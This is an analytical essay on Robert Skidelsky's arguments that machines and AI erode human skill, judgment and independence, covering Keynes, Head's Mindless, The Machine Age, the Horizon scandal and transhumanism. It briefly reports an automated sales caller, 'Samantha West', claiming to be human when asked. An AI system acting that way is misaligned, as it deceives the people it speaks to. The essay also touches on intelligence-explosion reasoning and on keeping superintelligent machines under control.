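# Robert Skidelsky on how machines and AI erode human skill, judgment and independence

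## Machines, skill and leisure: Skidelsky's views from 2012 to 2022

Robert Skidelsky (1939–2026) was a British economic historian, best known for his three-volume life of the economist John Maynard Keynes. He taught at Warwick from 1978 until he retired in 2006. He left Labour in 1981 to help found the Social Democratic Party, entered the House of Lords in 1991, later spoke for the Conservatives on Treasury matters, and sat as an independent from 2001. *Never afraid to speak or to change his mind* (2026), a tribute in the parliamentary magazine The House, describes him as something of a political nomad. He died on 15 April 2026 at the age of 86, according to the University of Warwick's obituary, *Reflections on the life and work of Emeritus Professor Lord Skidelsky* (2026). In his last decade and a half he wrote repeatedly about how machines affect the people who rely on them. He came to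 believe that handing work and judgment to machines makes people less skilled, less free and less human. In 2012, however, he was mostly hopeful about automation because he thought it could free people from work, and skill was only a minor part of his argument.

Four terms need defining first because writers on automation often conflate them. *Deskilling* is the loss of skill from a job or a worker when an employer divides the work into simple steps or hands it to a machine, as happened to Britain's handloom weavers with the power loom. *Skill atrophy* is the weakening of an ability a person already has because a machine now does the task. For example, a driver who has followed satellite navigation for years may no longer be able to cross town without it. *Dependence* is relying on a technical system so completely that people cannot manage if it fails. A city can depend on electronic payments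 in this way even if none of its residents has lost a skill. *Mindlessness* is acting by externally set rules without using one's own judgment, as even a very able person may do when reading from a script. The term comes from *Mindless* (2024), the US title of Skidelsky's book *The Machine Age* (2023). An earlier book by another author, which Skidelsky reviewed in 2014, is also called *Mindless*.

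### Keynes's three-hour day

Skidelsky took his question from Keynes. In 1930, as the Great Depression set in, Keynes looked a hundred years ahead in a short essay, *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*. He expected machines to keep raising workers' hourly output. He also assumed that material needs have a limit, and that once people reached it they would take further gains as free time. Western societies would then produce four or five times as much wealth per head on a 15-hour week, or three hours a day. Skidelsky and Skidelsky (2012) retold this forecast in *How Much is Enough?*, a Carnegie Council talk presenting the book of the same name that Robert had written with his son Edward, a philosopher. Keynes called the displacement of labour by machines "technological unemployment" and thought it a cause for optimism.

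Keynes was about right on income. In the introduction to *Mindless* (Other Press, 2024), Skidelsky wrote that real income per head in rich countries had risen roughly fivefold since 1930, from $5,000 to $25,000 in 1990 dollars. But the full-time working week had shrunk only from about 50 hours to 40. *How to achieve shorter working hours* (2019), Skidelsky's report for Labour's shadow chancellor, John McDonnell, showed that the decline in Britain stopped around 1980. British full-time employees still worked 42.5 hours a week in 2018.

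Skidelsky's introduction gives three reasons for the failure. First, Keynes ignored the difference between needs and wants. Needs can be met, but people want things because others have them, and advertisers encourage this. People in a richer society can therefore feel just as short of goods as people in a poor one. Second, Keynes treated work purely as a burden people accept for the pay, when it is "both a curse and the condition of a meaningful life". Third, he assumed that everyone would share in the gains from efficiency. Those gains went largely to people with the power to claim them, and many people now work longer than they would like just to keep what they have.

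These reasons also leave out an arithmetical problem. Income rose fivefold while hours fell by a fifth, so output per hour rose a little over sixfold, if the same share of the population works. Keynes forecast at least four times the income from three-tenths of the hours, which required at least a thirteenfold rise. At the productivity rich countries reached, a 15-hour week would yield a little under twice the average income of 1930. They therefore could not have had both the income and the leisure Keynes predicted, however fairly they shared the proceeds. But they could have had much more leisure than they took, and leisure was the part of the forecast Skidelsky cared about.

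The second reason bears most directly on skill, and Skidelsky's view of it changed. In 2012 he told the Carnegie Council that some people may "discover their souls in their jobs", but he doubted that many did so on an assembly line, and he said that the class in charge of things rather likes this explanation. A year later, in the Vienna speech *How Much Is Enough?*, Skidelsky (2013) put "the joys of work" first among six possible explanations for long hours, then discounted it, citing British evidence that 80% of workers had limited commitment to their employers' goals. In the later book, however, he counted the neglect of work's meaning as one of Keynes's three mistakes. A worker replaced by a machine benefits if work is only a burden and somebody still pays him, but if work also gives his life shape, he loses something that money and free time may not replace.

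In the Vienna speech, Skidelsky considered two ways out of technological unemployment, and much of his later argument depends on the choice he made between them. One came from E. F. Schumacher, author of *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), who wanted to halt or reverse the division of labour and return to small-scale, largely artisan production. Work would stay at the centre of life because it lets people use and develop their faculties. The other was to accept the machines and cut everyone's hours. Skidelsky chose the second because he thought it more sensible to build on economic progress than to try to "uninvent the wheel". He was prepared to lose much of the skill that Schumacher's approach would have kept in work, and looked to leisure for the exercise of human abilities instead.

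That argument relies heavily on leisure, by which the two Skidelskys meant activity, more strenuous than rest, that people undertake for its own sake. They took the idea from Aristotle. Leisure is one of seven "basic goods" in their account of a good life, with health, security, respect, personality (roughly, the ability to plan one's own life), harmony with nature and friendship, but skill is not among them. The American judge Richard Posner criticised their treatment of leisure in *Working 9 to 12* (2012), a review reprinted in India's Business Standard. He thought the Skidelskys said too little about what people would do with their time beyond playing football in the park, making their own furniture and strumming the guitar with friends. He also thought that anyone who asks people to work half as long for half the pay should give them a better answer.

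The jibe about half the pay is not quite fair, because the Skidelskys also proposed a basic income, which the state would pay to everyone whether or not they worked. The rest of the objection is stronger. Making furniture well takes years of practice, and a shorter week gives people time to practise but not the discipline or a teacher. Robert Skidelsky partly conceded this in Vienna when he said that people need education for leisure.

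### The 2014 review of Simon Head

In April 2014 Skidelsky reviewed Simon Head's *Mindless: Why Smarter Machines Are Making Dumber Humans* for *The New York Review of Books*, under the title *The Programmed Prospect Before Us*. Head was a journalist turned academic who wrote about technology at work. The review is Skidelsky's fullest treatment of skill from these years, and it opens with Adam Smith's pin factory. Smith saw that dividing pin-making into separate operations multiplies what each worker produces. But each worker then needs to know only his own operation, not how to make a pin, and Smith expected a life of such work to leave him about as stupid and ignorant as a human being can become.

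Henry Ford's car plants applied the same principle with a moving line that carried the work from one man to the next. The labour needed to produce a Model T fell from 12.5 man-hours to 1.33. Cars became cheaper, and sales grew so much that carmaking took on far more workers than the new methods had displaced. Economists usually cite this sort of result against the Luddites, the skilled workers who smashed textile machinery in the Midlands and the North of England between 1811 and 1817. Skidelsky accepted the result but pointed out that the Luddites were also protesting against the loss of their skills and communities. They understood that a person who has no chance to use a skill has less earning power. The rise in living standards that followed discredited them, but strong unions and wider schooling had a good deal to do with that rise.

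A moving assembly line must not stop, so managers need close control over how each person works. Frederick Winslow Taylor's method, called scientific management, was to break every job into small tasks and prescribe how workers should do them. Head sees this as the division of labour taken to its logical extreme, and says it deskills workers. William Henry Leffingwell, a disciple of Taylor's, began applying the method to services in the 1920s.

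Head's own contribution is to trace it into the computer age. He describes "Computer Business Systems", which have three connected parts. Networks link every employee's workstation to all the others. Data warehouses hold the information managers need to monitor staff in real time and check them against set targets. Expert systems, programs that imitate human reasoning, take over some of the thinking that a personal service requires, often by giving the employee a script. In Head's terms, "process" displaces "practice" in these systems. Process is a series of operations and the way they relate to one another. Practice is the tacit knowledge and skill that people build up by doing a job, most of which they could not write down.

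This combines deskilling with mindlessness, which don't always occur together. A nurse on a rigid protocol may keep all her skill for years without being allowed to use it, while a replacement trained only on the protocol may never acquire it. Skidelsky thought Head had shown convincingly that such systems had spread deep into services, but he was less sure that they worked as well as their makers claimed. He complained that Head was too ready to take engineering manuals for reality, and should have talked to the designers or gone to work undercover in a warehouse. Workers also resist, as Cathay Pacific's flight attendants did in 2012 when they threatened to stop smiling after the airline tried to speed up their work.

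Skidelsky disagreed with Head most about the remedy. Head blamed business culture rather than technology, pointed to firms in Germany, Scandinavia and elsewhere that raise their workers' skills, and wanted politics to make such firms the norm. Skidelsky called the book at heart "a lament for a vanished world", that of the 1950s and 1960s, and recalled with some relish what British cars, food and shop hours had been like then. His more serious criticism was that Head had missed an implication of his own evidence. He thought an employer who can reduce people to something close to robots has little reason to keep them. Amazon had bought Kiva, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no algorithm can handle the complex situations that call for intelligence. Skidelsky replied, without trying to refute this, that most of the jobs in Head's book no longer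 called for intelligence. The managers supplied it and the workers followed rules, and he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not follow the same rules.

On this account, deskilling is a stage on the way to automation, so there is little point in fighting to put the skill back. Skidelsky drew the lesson "Less (human) work, less consumption, more leisure", which he admitted Head had not intended. The reasoning is strong for a warehouse but weaker for a hospital or a school, where patients or pupils also lose something when the service no longer involves judgment, and extra leisure for the former staff does not give it back. The argument has also dated in one respect. Skidelsky was writing about work already reduced to rules, but language models now hold unscripted conversations, so employers can replace workers without deskilling their jobs first.

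Head had studied call-centre scripts in an earlier book, and Skidelsky used telephone work as his own example of the step from script to machine. Michael Scherer, a bureau chief at *Time* magazine, had taken a call from a "Samantha West" who offered him a deal on health insurance. When he asked whether she was a robot, the voice replied that it was human. When he asked again, the line went dead. The voice was a set of recorded messages in a program that insurance brokers had created. Skidelsky noted that people were still involved, but the brokers needed far fewer of them to sell the same amount of insurance. Orthodox economists expect cheaper selling to increase sales or free money for other spending, and so to replace the lost jobs. Skidelsky was not reassured, because orthodox economists had never had to deal with competition between humans and machines.

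A few employers did turn such savings into free time, as Skidelsky wanted. Simply Business, a call centre in Northampton, announced in 2019 that it would put up to 250 staff on a four-day week at full pay, because data analytics and email had cut the number of calls they needed to make. Skidelsky cited the case in his 2019 report and concluded that few employers would do the same unless somebody pushed them.

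### Automation and judgment, 2019–2020

That report returns to the pin factory for a different purpose. Bertrand Russell imagined an invention that lets the same workers make twice as many pins when the world already has all the pins it needs. In a sensible world everyone would work four hours instead of eight, but the owner may prefer to sack half of them. Skidelsky thought the result depended on bargaining power and policy, so he proposed a state job guarantee, a 35-hour week across the public sector within ten years, and more automation of office work to help pay for it.

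Up to this point the report repeats Skidelsky's 2014 position and adds a budget, but it also sets a limit on automation that is missing from the review. Skidelsky wrote that governments must resist the "logic of the unmanned", meaning the use of algorithms for decisions that require discretion, judgment and empathy. Before automating any service, they should decide how much of the decision-making to delegate. He doubted that replacing a nurse with a robot would improve care, and he noted that higher productivity may not be desirable in services that depend on personal contact. In 2014 he had observed that the class of jobs needing a human being was shrinking and had drawn the practical conclusion, but five years later he wanted to protect some of those jobs.

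Skidelsky still hoped that machines would bring leisure. In *The good life after work* (2019), a May column for Social Europe, he recalled the long tradition, from Aristotle to Keynes, of seeing machines as an escape from working for hire. He also warned that if the market alone decided, technology owners and highly educated workers would capture most of the gains, and the rest of the population might end up unemployed or in "physical and intellectual servitude". That December, Skidelsky (2019) was still complaining in *Economic possibilities for ourselves* that the literature on robots hardly ever looks beyond the world of work.

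Skidelsky went further in *Work in the Future* (Skidelsky and Craig, 2020), a collection of papers from a symposium he held in 2018. He edited it with Nan Craig, his colleague at the Centre for Global Studies. His own chapter asks whether technology is making people redundant "materially and spiritually", as producers of meaning as well as of wealth. He rejects three assumptions behind the optimistic answer: that machines will complement human abilities, that work matters only as a means to consumption, and that consumption can grow without limit. He later criticised Keynes for making the second assumption. The chapter concludes that policy should give far more attention to matching the pace of change to what a society can absorb.

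The sociologist Richard Sennett, another contributor to the volume, argues that the slow physical effort of learning to draw well also trains the mind to invent, so a tool that removes the effort may also remove the training. In their introduction, Skidelsky and Craig report his advice to be cautious about labour-saving technologies that "hollow out skills". The loss Sennett describes differs from that in the pin factory because no manager has simplified the job. A person starts using a convenient tool, and an ability weakens or never develops.

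In the same introduction, Skidelsky and Craig returned to the Luddites. Skidelsky had said in Vienna in 2013 that they were not wrong to fear machines, "just premature". Now he and Craig wrote that under carefully specified conditions the Luddites were correct about job losses, as the economist David Ricardo had recognised in their own time. Three years later, in *The Machine Age*, Skidelsky argued for reducing dependence on machines, and by 2025 he was calling himself a neo-Luddite.

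## The Machine Age, 2023: how reliance on machines diminishes people

Skidelsky (2023), in *The Machine Age*, argued that people now live as "wired up" parts of a technological system rather than just using machines, and that they depend on this system for how they fight, work, live and think. He thought that each increase in people's freedom to choose their circumstances seems to increase technology's power to control those circumstances. Allen Lane published the book in Britain on 2 November 2023. A German edition, *Werden wir ersetzt* ("Will we be replaced"), came out in April 2024, and Other Press published the book in the United States as *Mindless* on 8 October 2024.

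Skidelsky divided the book into three stories, about jobs, freedom and survival. His case against relying on machines runs through all three and contains four claims: people lose the skills of their work, adopt the machine's rules as their own, fall into the power of whoever controls systems they do not understand, and could not live if the networks stopped. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

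### Mechanical philosophy

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle announced the "age of machinery" in 1829, and Skidelsky built the book on Carlyle's description of it. Carlyle saw a new civilisation with practical arts based on science, a systematic division of labour, impersonal bureaucracy and, above all, what he called mechanical philosophy, the view that nature, people and society are machines that can be improved by design. On this view, human behaviour follows laws, as falling bodies do, and anyone who learns them can use them to build a better society. Skidelsky used the word "technology" for the application of this philosophy, first to the organisation of work and then to the organisation of life, so a time-and-motion study counts as technology even if it involves no machinery.

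His target was therefore a way of thinking more than any device, and some reviewers missed this. In *'The Machine Age' by Robert Skidelsky*, Andrei Rogobete of the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics found the book "unduly negative" about technology. He thought Skidelsky treated technology almost entirely as a means for capital to exploit labour, and so neglected better working conditions and the role of military research. The point about working conditions is fair, but in his prologue Skidelsky calls military competition the principal driver of innovation in history. And although he named capitalism as the chief reason technology became self-propelling, he denied that abolishing capitalism would make technology humane. O'Connell (2023), reviewing the book for the New Statesman in *The techno-optimist fallacy*, made the opposite complaint, that Skidelsky was too cautious to criticise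 capitalism seriously.

### Lost skills and upskilling

Skidelsky called work in the machine age "a world of lost skills". He gave examples in *Will Artificial Intelligence replace us?* (2024), a lecture at Brompton Oratory in London. Nobody needs invisible mending now that people throw away clothes with holes in them. Handwriting gave way to the typewriter, and predictive text is taking over the act of writing. Doctors have become technicians who read computer print-outs and no longer have to know their patients. London taxi drivers follow satellite navigation and no longer have to learn "the Knowledge", the mental map of the city's streets.

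Skidelsky measured none of these losses, and they differ in kind. The doctors, if he was right about them, have been deskilled, because their job now requires less of them. A writer who relies on predictive text may suffer skill atrophy. Invisible mending declined because new clothes became cheap, and no machine took over the mender's task. The taxi example is wrong as stated, because London's black-cab drivers still had to learn the Knowledge in 2024, and only minicab drivers could work without it. A more defensible claim would be that satellite navigation lets unskilled drivers compete with skilled ones, much as the power loom let factory hands compete with weavers.

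Skidelsky's best example is an imaginary worker whose augmented-reality goggles lay instructions over what he sees. He follows them step by step and makes an acceptable pair of shoes. Skidelsky thought it would be odd to say that this worker knows how to make shoes, though an optimist would call this upskilling because he could not make them before. If the goggles break, he has to stop, and he would not know what to do for a customer with an unusual foot. He works mindlessly and depends on the goggles, though he has not lost a skill, because he never had one. A learner might use the goggles as an apprentice uses a master, and need them less each month. That will depend largely on whether his employer has any reason to let him learn.

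Skidelsky used the example to answer the common claim that training will let workers keep up. In 2019 he had already called upskilling a mirage, and quoted a World Economic Forum commentary that called worries about America's 3.5 million truck drivers "misdirected". He mainly doubted that people had the ability to keep up. In *Will the population become redundant?*, a 2018 lecture in Vienna, he discussed the optimists' favourite case, chess, where a strong player working with a strong computer could beat the computer alone. He saw no reason why human mental capacity in general should grow as fast as that of machines. He thought a minority would be able to "race with the machines", while a substantial fraction of people would fall behind. The best chess programs now gain little from a human partner, which supports his view. But he did not say how large a fraction would fall behind, or look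 at what training programmes achieve.

Skidelsky was stronger on how long it takes for new jobs to replace lost ones. Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 23 shillings in 1800 to 6 in 1830, and some 240,000 of their jobs disappeared between 1829 and 1860. New work did come, but such transitions have taken up to a century, too long to help the people laid off. *The balance of power between humans and machines* (The Spectator Australia, 2023) called this argument bracing and added a recent example: the standard advice a few years earlier had been to learn to code, which ChatGPT could now do. Workers may therefore retrain for jobs that machines take over soon after they qualify.

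Bardalai (2024), reviewing *The Machine Age* for the Society of Professional Economists, judged this the strongest part of the book but disliked its broad generalisations, such as the claim that most people work both to earn money and to do something worthwhile. She asked whether more people would not naturally come to see work as just a cost if jobs were getting worse, as Skidelsky maintained. He could have answered that this attitude is a result of deskilling and not evidence against it, but he had no figures for how many people used to see work differently.

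Skidelsky also conceded in the Oratory lecture that new technologies make workers learn new skills, some of which rest on theory and not just on finding out what works. His evidence shows losses of skill in particular trades but does not show that people have less skill overall. It fits his forecast, which CEME mentions, of a labour market divided into "lovely and lousy" jobs.

### Obeying the machine's rules

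The worker in the goggles follows instructions because somebody pays him to. Skidelsky thought people were coming to follow such instructions voluntarily in the rest of their lives too. He credited Carlyle with noticing that machinery changes a whole society when people internalise "mechanical axioms", adopting as their own the norms that engineers prescribe. They would then obey Big Brother, the ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because "he talked to us in an irresistibly rational way", rather than from fear or even love.

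In the workplace this goes back to Taylor's scientific management. O'Connell quotes a passage in which Skidelsky supposes that employers have got people to behave "like robots for 90 per cent of their time". To deal with the other 10 per cent, engineers might give robots emotional and ethical intelligence and do without people altogether, or extinguish whatever is still human in people, since it gets in the way of using them efficiently.

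On life outside work, Skidelsky criticized a question from Rick Fernandez, Google's head of learning and development, about how people can "optimize" their lives and be their best selves. He said it confuses process with purpose. An arrangement can be optimal only for some aim, and someone who lets an app plan the most productive possible day has not asked what the day is for. What is optimal for a criminal or a government may also be very bad for everyone else.

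Failing to use one's judgment is one kind of mindlessness. Skidelsky did not define "mindless" in the book's preface, introduction or glossary, although the glossary explains terms as familiar as "the internet". The nearest he came was the entry for "robot", a word first used for a human-looking machine that "performed tasks unthinkingly". In the Oratory lecture, he said that the part of a person no machine can replace is what people used to call the soul and now call the mind. This suggests a second, larger meaning, in which a mindless person has lost what makes him human, which is much worse than failing to use his judgment.

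In a 2024 interview for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Can We Avoid a Franken-Future with AI?*, it was the interviewer, Lynn Parramore, who suggested that AI conditions people to "think like algorithms" and may be making them "stupider". Skidelsky himself said that people become "zombie-like and prisoners of a logic that is essentially alien". He was objecting to whose rules people live by and made no claim about their intelligence.

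Skidelsky had little evidence that people were internalising such rules. He relied on the dystopian novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin, Aldous Huxley and Orwell, and on the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's 1786 design for a prison in which an unseen governor could watch every cell from a tower, so that the prisoners would police themselves. The historian David Edgerton, in *Human Says No*, a review for Literary Review, objected that this is "not a book about machines, but about books". His objection is strongest here, because a novelist can show what willing obedience would be like but not how common it is. The Panopticon is also an awkward illustration, because Bentham's prisoners behave well for fear of being seen and know that the rules are not their own. A driver who follows the satnav past a turning he knows to be quicker is closer to what Skidelsky meant.

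### Systems nobody can question: the Horizon case

People may also obey a system because they cannot tell whether it is right. Skidelsky wrote that hardly any more people understand computers today than once understood the forces of nature. They use computers "without comprehending them", which gives power to the people who control them, as ignorance of nature once gave power to priests and witch doctors. Egyptian priests had a hidden man speak through a tube into a statue of the god Re, and worshippers who didn't know about the tube believed the god was speaking. At the end of *The Machine Age*, Skidelsky warned that the Machine could "make infants" of everyone who has no control over it.

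The comparison with priests partly undermines Skidelsky's case. If people never understood the forces they lived by, their ignorance of computers is not a lost ability, and neither deskilling nor atrophy describes it. But somebody now owns the technology they do not understand, and can alter it, collect what people put into it and refuse to explain it. In *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI*, his launch lecture for the book, Skidelsky (2023) accordingly spoke about power rather than skill, saying that dependence on technology gives the state and the big platforms immense means of surveillance and control.

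In the interview he gave a real example, the British postmasters. From 1999 Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, showed shortfalls in branch accounts that often did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran the branches for theft and false accounting. Skidelsky said that "thousands" of them were wrongly convicted because of a faulty machine "which no one really knew was faulty". He was wrong on both points. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, in the first volume of its report in July 2025, put the number of convictions at about 1,000. Thousands more people lost money, contracts or homes, and the inquiry put the number eligible for redress at about 10,000. It also found that people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, or should have known, that Horizon could produce false figures.

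The postmasters still knew how to keep accounts. Many saw that the figures were wrong and rang the helpline to say so, but they could not get the records that would have shown why. The people who trusted the machine were the ones who failed. Investigators took a shortfall on a screen as proof of theft, and the courts presumed that a computer works properly unless there is evidence that it does not. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The main problem was misplaced trust, but the investigators also showed some mindlessness, and those who knew of the faults and kept quiet did something worse.

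Skidelsky used the Horizon case to make a point about accountability, and it supports that point well. He added that people cannot hold systems to account unless they can make them transparent, and that even programmers struggle to understand how AI works. But Horizon was an ordinary accounting program with faults that engineers could find and sometimes did. If the Post Office had disclosed the faults, many defendants would have gone free, and the branches could have kept using computers.

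### "The Machine Stops"

Horizon did harm while it was running, but Skidelsky also feared what would happen if the systems people depend on stopped. He borrowed from the historian Misha Glenny a list of four "horsemen of the modern apocalypse": weapons of mass destruction, global warming, pandemics and dependence on networks. He told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that if the networks fail, much of the human race "simply starves and disappears".

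He illustrated this with E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops", published in 1909 (he said 1906 in the interview). In his retelling, people live underground and rely on a machine for air, food and everything else, and they all die when it stops. He left out many details that would have supported his argument. Each person lives alone in an identical room and summons food, music and conversation with a button. Their bodies have grown feeble from disuse. Nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole, because each engineer has learned only his own part. When faults appear, people complain to a committee and then get used to them. Contrary to Skidelsky's retelling, some people survive on the surface without the Machine, and Forster leaves the future to them.

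Forster's plot combines several of Skidelsky's fears, but people can depend on machines without the other fears coming true, and they did so before computers. A London clerk in 1900 could not have fed himself if the trains had stopped. Skidelsky answered that with the new technology "it only needs one thing to go wrong" to have enormous effects. That is plausible for systems that share the same software or power supply, but he did not examine any breakdown to see how far the damage spread or how quickly people improvised. Organisations can also take ordinary precautions, such as keeping spare capacity and paper records and having staff practise working without the system.

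### Spiritual extinction and the choice

These precautions would not have been enough for Skidelsky, because he thought people could keep every system running and still face *spiritual extinction*, a future in which they survive physically but lose what makes them human. His model was Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), where the rulers use chemical and psychological treatment to remove freedom. In a 1961 lecture, Huxley predicted that drugs and propaganda would soon let governments take away people's liberties in such a way that they would "rather enjoy it".

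Skidelsky said in the interview that "humanness consists of imperfection." People create culture, he wrote, by turning their failings into moral and aesthetic values. The goal of mechanical philosophy, he argued, is to remove those failings, which would leave people nothing to make culture from.

This argument proves less than he wanted. A doctor who cures a disease, or an engineer who corrects an accounting error, removes one failing and leaves people still imperfect. Skidelsky was also inconsistent about how far the danger extends. Near the start of the Oratory lecture he said that machines had enhanced humanness in the past and were likely to diminish it as their capacity grows relative to ours. Later he said that if being human means more than being robotic, *every* encroachment of robots reduces it. The earlier statement is easier to defend, because it allows for machines, such as the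 washing machine, that do not diminish people. It is also hard to say what evidence would show that spiritual extinction had begun, since people in Huxley's world would say they were happy.

In the preface Skidelsky asked whether his generation should advise its grandchildren to look for technical solutions to the dangers that technology has created, or to depend less on machines. He had come to believe that technical solutions might "salvage fragments of human life" but would destroy everything that gives it value. Only depending less on machines made human sense to him. But that required people to recover a framework of thought in which religion and science both guide them, and he thought it "inconceivable" that enough people would do so in time.

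Skidelsky placed what hope he had in disaster. He borrowed the idea of an "optimal crisis" from the economist Albert Hirschman, meaning one deep enough to change people's minds but not so deep that it wipes them out. He added that nobody can arrange such a crisis or should try. At the launch he called this "qualified optimism".

Skidelsky made the choice starker than it is. An independent audit of Horizon would have been a technical fix that also made the postmasters less dependent on the Post Office's word. A hospital that keeps paper records and practises using them is also less dependent on its computers. Such fixes help much less with lost skill and mindless obedience, for which the usual remedy is more instructions.

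Skidelsky said little about what less dependence would involve day to day, and reviewers reacted differently to this. The AI researcher Erik J. Larson approved in his Los Angeles Review of Books review, "Mindless Machines, Mindless Myths", which Mind Matters' *Erik J. Larson Reviews Sobering Recent Book on AI Shaping Society* (2025) quotes at length. Larson regarded the problems as "civilizational, not technological" and thought Skidelsky was offering a change of attitude, from excitement about innovation back to understanding. He was much less persuaded by fears of rogue AI because he saw no evidence of machines "coming alive", though a machine need not be alive to do serious harm. O'Connell finished the book unsure what to take from it.

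Skidelsky was more practical in the 2024 interview. He thought better growth, job guarantees and "proper training programs" would make people more content, which would make the larger dangers easier to deal with politically. A year earlier he had dismissed training as a general answer to automation, but he still thought it worth paying for.

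## The case against transhumanism and the singularity, 2023 to 2024

Skidelsky wanted people to depend less on machines, so he opposed merging with them. *Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological and mental limits. Many transhumanists also expect a *singularity*, the supposed point at which machines surpass people in every ability and then improve themselves. Skidelsky thought this was mechanical philosophy carried "to the point of madness".

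Skidelsky (2023) began with Elon Musk, calling him in *FrankenTech* in many respects the Victor Frankenstein of our time. Four weeks earlier, in March 2023, Musk had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. His company Neuralink makes brain implants, and had shown a pig with a chip in its head and then a monkey playing a video game by thought. Musk talked about treating memory loss and blindness, but also about "superhuman cognition", with chips that people would swap for a newer model every few years. Skidelsky replied that all this was hypothetical and that Neuralink was struggling to keep its monkeys alive. Nine months after the article appeared, the company put an implant into a paralysed man, who used it to move a cursor and play chess.

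In the column, Skidelsky also criticized the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that the singularity would come by 2045 and that self-replicating robots might then fill the universe with intelligence. Skidelsky presented this as a future in which machines replace people, but Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines and share in what followed. Skidelsky would probably not have found that more attractive.

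Skidelsky doubted that a pause would happen. He thought that governments in conflict would not give up new weapons, and he saw little sign that technology leaders grasped the ethics of what they made. Musk was reportedly already working on a rival to OpenAI, which he announced that July. In November, in his launch lecture for *The Machine Age*, Skidelsky added that AI's medical uses make it especially hard to switch off, because it may save more people than the millions it may kill.

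### Three Frankensteins

In *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, a lecture at Bard College on 19 November 2024, Skidelsky (2024) described three Frankensteins who tried to create gods and created monsters. The first was Mary Shelley's scientist, who wants to banish disease and win glory for it, but whose creature becomes a killer. Skidelsky took the moral from Victor's dying advice to "avoid ambition", even in science, but left out the doubt Victor voices immediately afterwards, that another man may succeed where he failed. Skidelsky also mentioned, but did not pursue, the theory that the creature turned violent because its maker hated it. If that is right, Victor's mistake was neglect, and a more careful maker might have avoided the disaster.

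The second was John von Neumann (1903–57), the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory, design early computers and build the atomic and hydrogen bombs. In Skidelsky's telling, he hoped that mathematics would make it possible to run human affairs by reason. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem destroyed that hope in 1930, and von Neumann turned to weapons, even advocating a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb. He accepted that scientists were making a monster but said it would be "unethical" for them not to do what they knew was feasible, whatever the consequences. Skidelsky thought the same attitude drives AI research and leaves no point at which a scientist should stop.

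The history is less reliable than it sounds because Skidelsky relied heavily on Benjamín Labatut's novel *The MANIAC* (2023). Labatut tells von Neumann's life through invented monologues by people who knew him, including the physicist Richard Feynman. Skidelsky quoted a sentence from the novel as something Feynman had "pointed out", but it is probably Labatut's. The phrase about von Neumann becoming "a mind for hire" after Gödel's theorem is also Labatut's. The "unethical" remark has better support because O'Connell quotes it from *The Machine Age*, which Skidelsky wrote before he had read the novel.

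Skidelsky also overstated Gödel's theorem, saying that no formal system can be both complete and consistent. The theorem applies only to systems that contain enough arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list. It does not cover elementary geometry, which is both complete and consistent. Von Neumann's singularity was also vaguer than the one in the lecture. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, who recorded the remark, wrote about ever faster technological change and did not mention machines surpassing people.

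In a lecture about monsters, Skidelsky conceded that von Neumann, had he lived, could have argued that his computer and the threat of mutual destruction had together held off thermonuclear war for seventy years.

### The chain of reasoning

Skidelsky cast today's transhumanists as the third Frankenstein and named three philosophers as their leaders, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. He said their creed was *longtermism*, the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to the interests of people who may live in the far future. He said their method was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available.

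He set out their reasoning step by step. The right action is the one that produces the most utility in the long run. Everyone's utility counts equally, including that of people not yet born, and because there may be vastly more of them, the living have only a small claim. Utility depends on the capacity to create value, which is intelligence, so the aim becomes to maximize intelligence. Machines can be more intelligent than people. A machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines, so it designs a better one, which does the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Such minds would need neither human bodies nor the Earth, and could spread through space and last as long as there was energy to run them. Living people would then matter only as a means to that future.

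The argument fails at the step from utility to intelligence. A utilitarian cares about how well lives go, and a brilliant machine that felt nothing would add nothing to total wellbeing. Bostrom himself made this point in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a civilisation full of technological marvels but with nobody conscious in it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children and regarded as a catastrophe.

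The phrase "endowment of negentropy", which Skidelsky used, means the universe's stock of usable energy. It comes from a 2003 essay in which Bostrom considered how many lives that energy could support, but concluded that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed. Skidelsky also quoted the line that the first ultra-intelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make" without naming its author, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote it in 1965. He left out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which would have complicated his story. By 1998, according to a fragment quoted in the New Statesman (2023), Good suspected that such machines would bring extinction instead of survival. Like Skidelsky, he thought international competition would make them impossible to stop.

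### How accurate is the portrait?

Bostrom is a transhumanist who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Ord and MacAskill are better known for longtermism and effective altruism, which do not require anyone to alter human nature. Someone may want to protect future generations so that they can go on living as people do now. Effective altruists have also spent a great deal on malaria nets and other help for people alive today, which is hard to reconcile with Skidelsky's statement that they put the unborn first.

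Skidelsky quoted the philosopher Émile Torres as calling transhumanism possibly "the most dangerous secular belief system in the world", but Torres was describing longtermism, in an essay called *Against Longtermism*. Skidelsky also told his audience that Bostrom "is head of" Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed seven months earlier, in April 2024. He named MacAskill as head of the Global Priorities Institute, whose founding director was Hilary Greaves. *A Tale of Frankenstein*, the version of the lecture on his own website (Skidelsky, 2024), calls Torres "Eric". The Levy Economics Institute's working paper version corrects the name, but both versions describe the Future of Humanity Institute as still open.

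The groups Skidelsky muddled together did overlap. They shared donors and ideas, Bostrom belonged to more than one of them, and he and Ord worked at the same institute. But Skidelsky needed to identify someone who accepted every step in his chain, from utility to the replacement of humanity, and he did not.

### His objections

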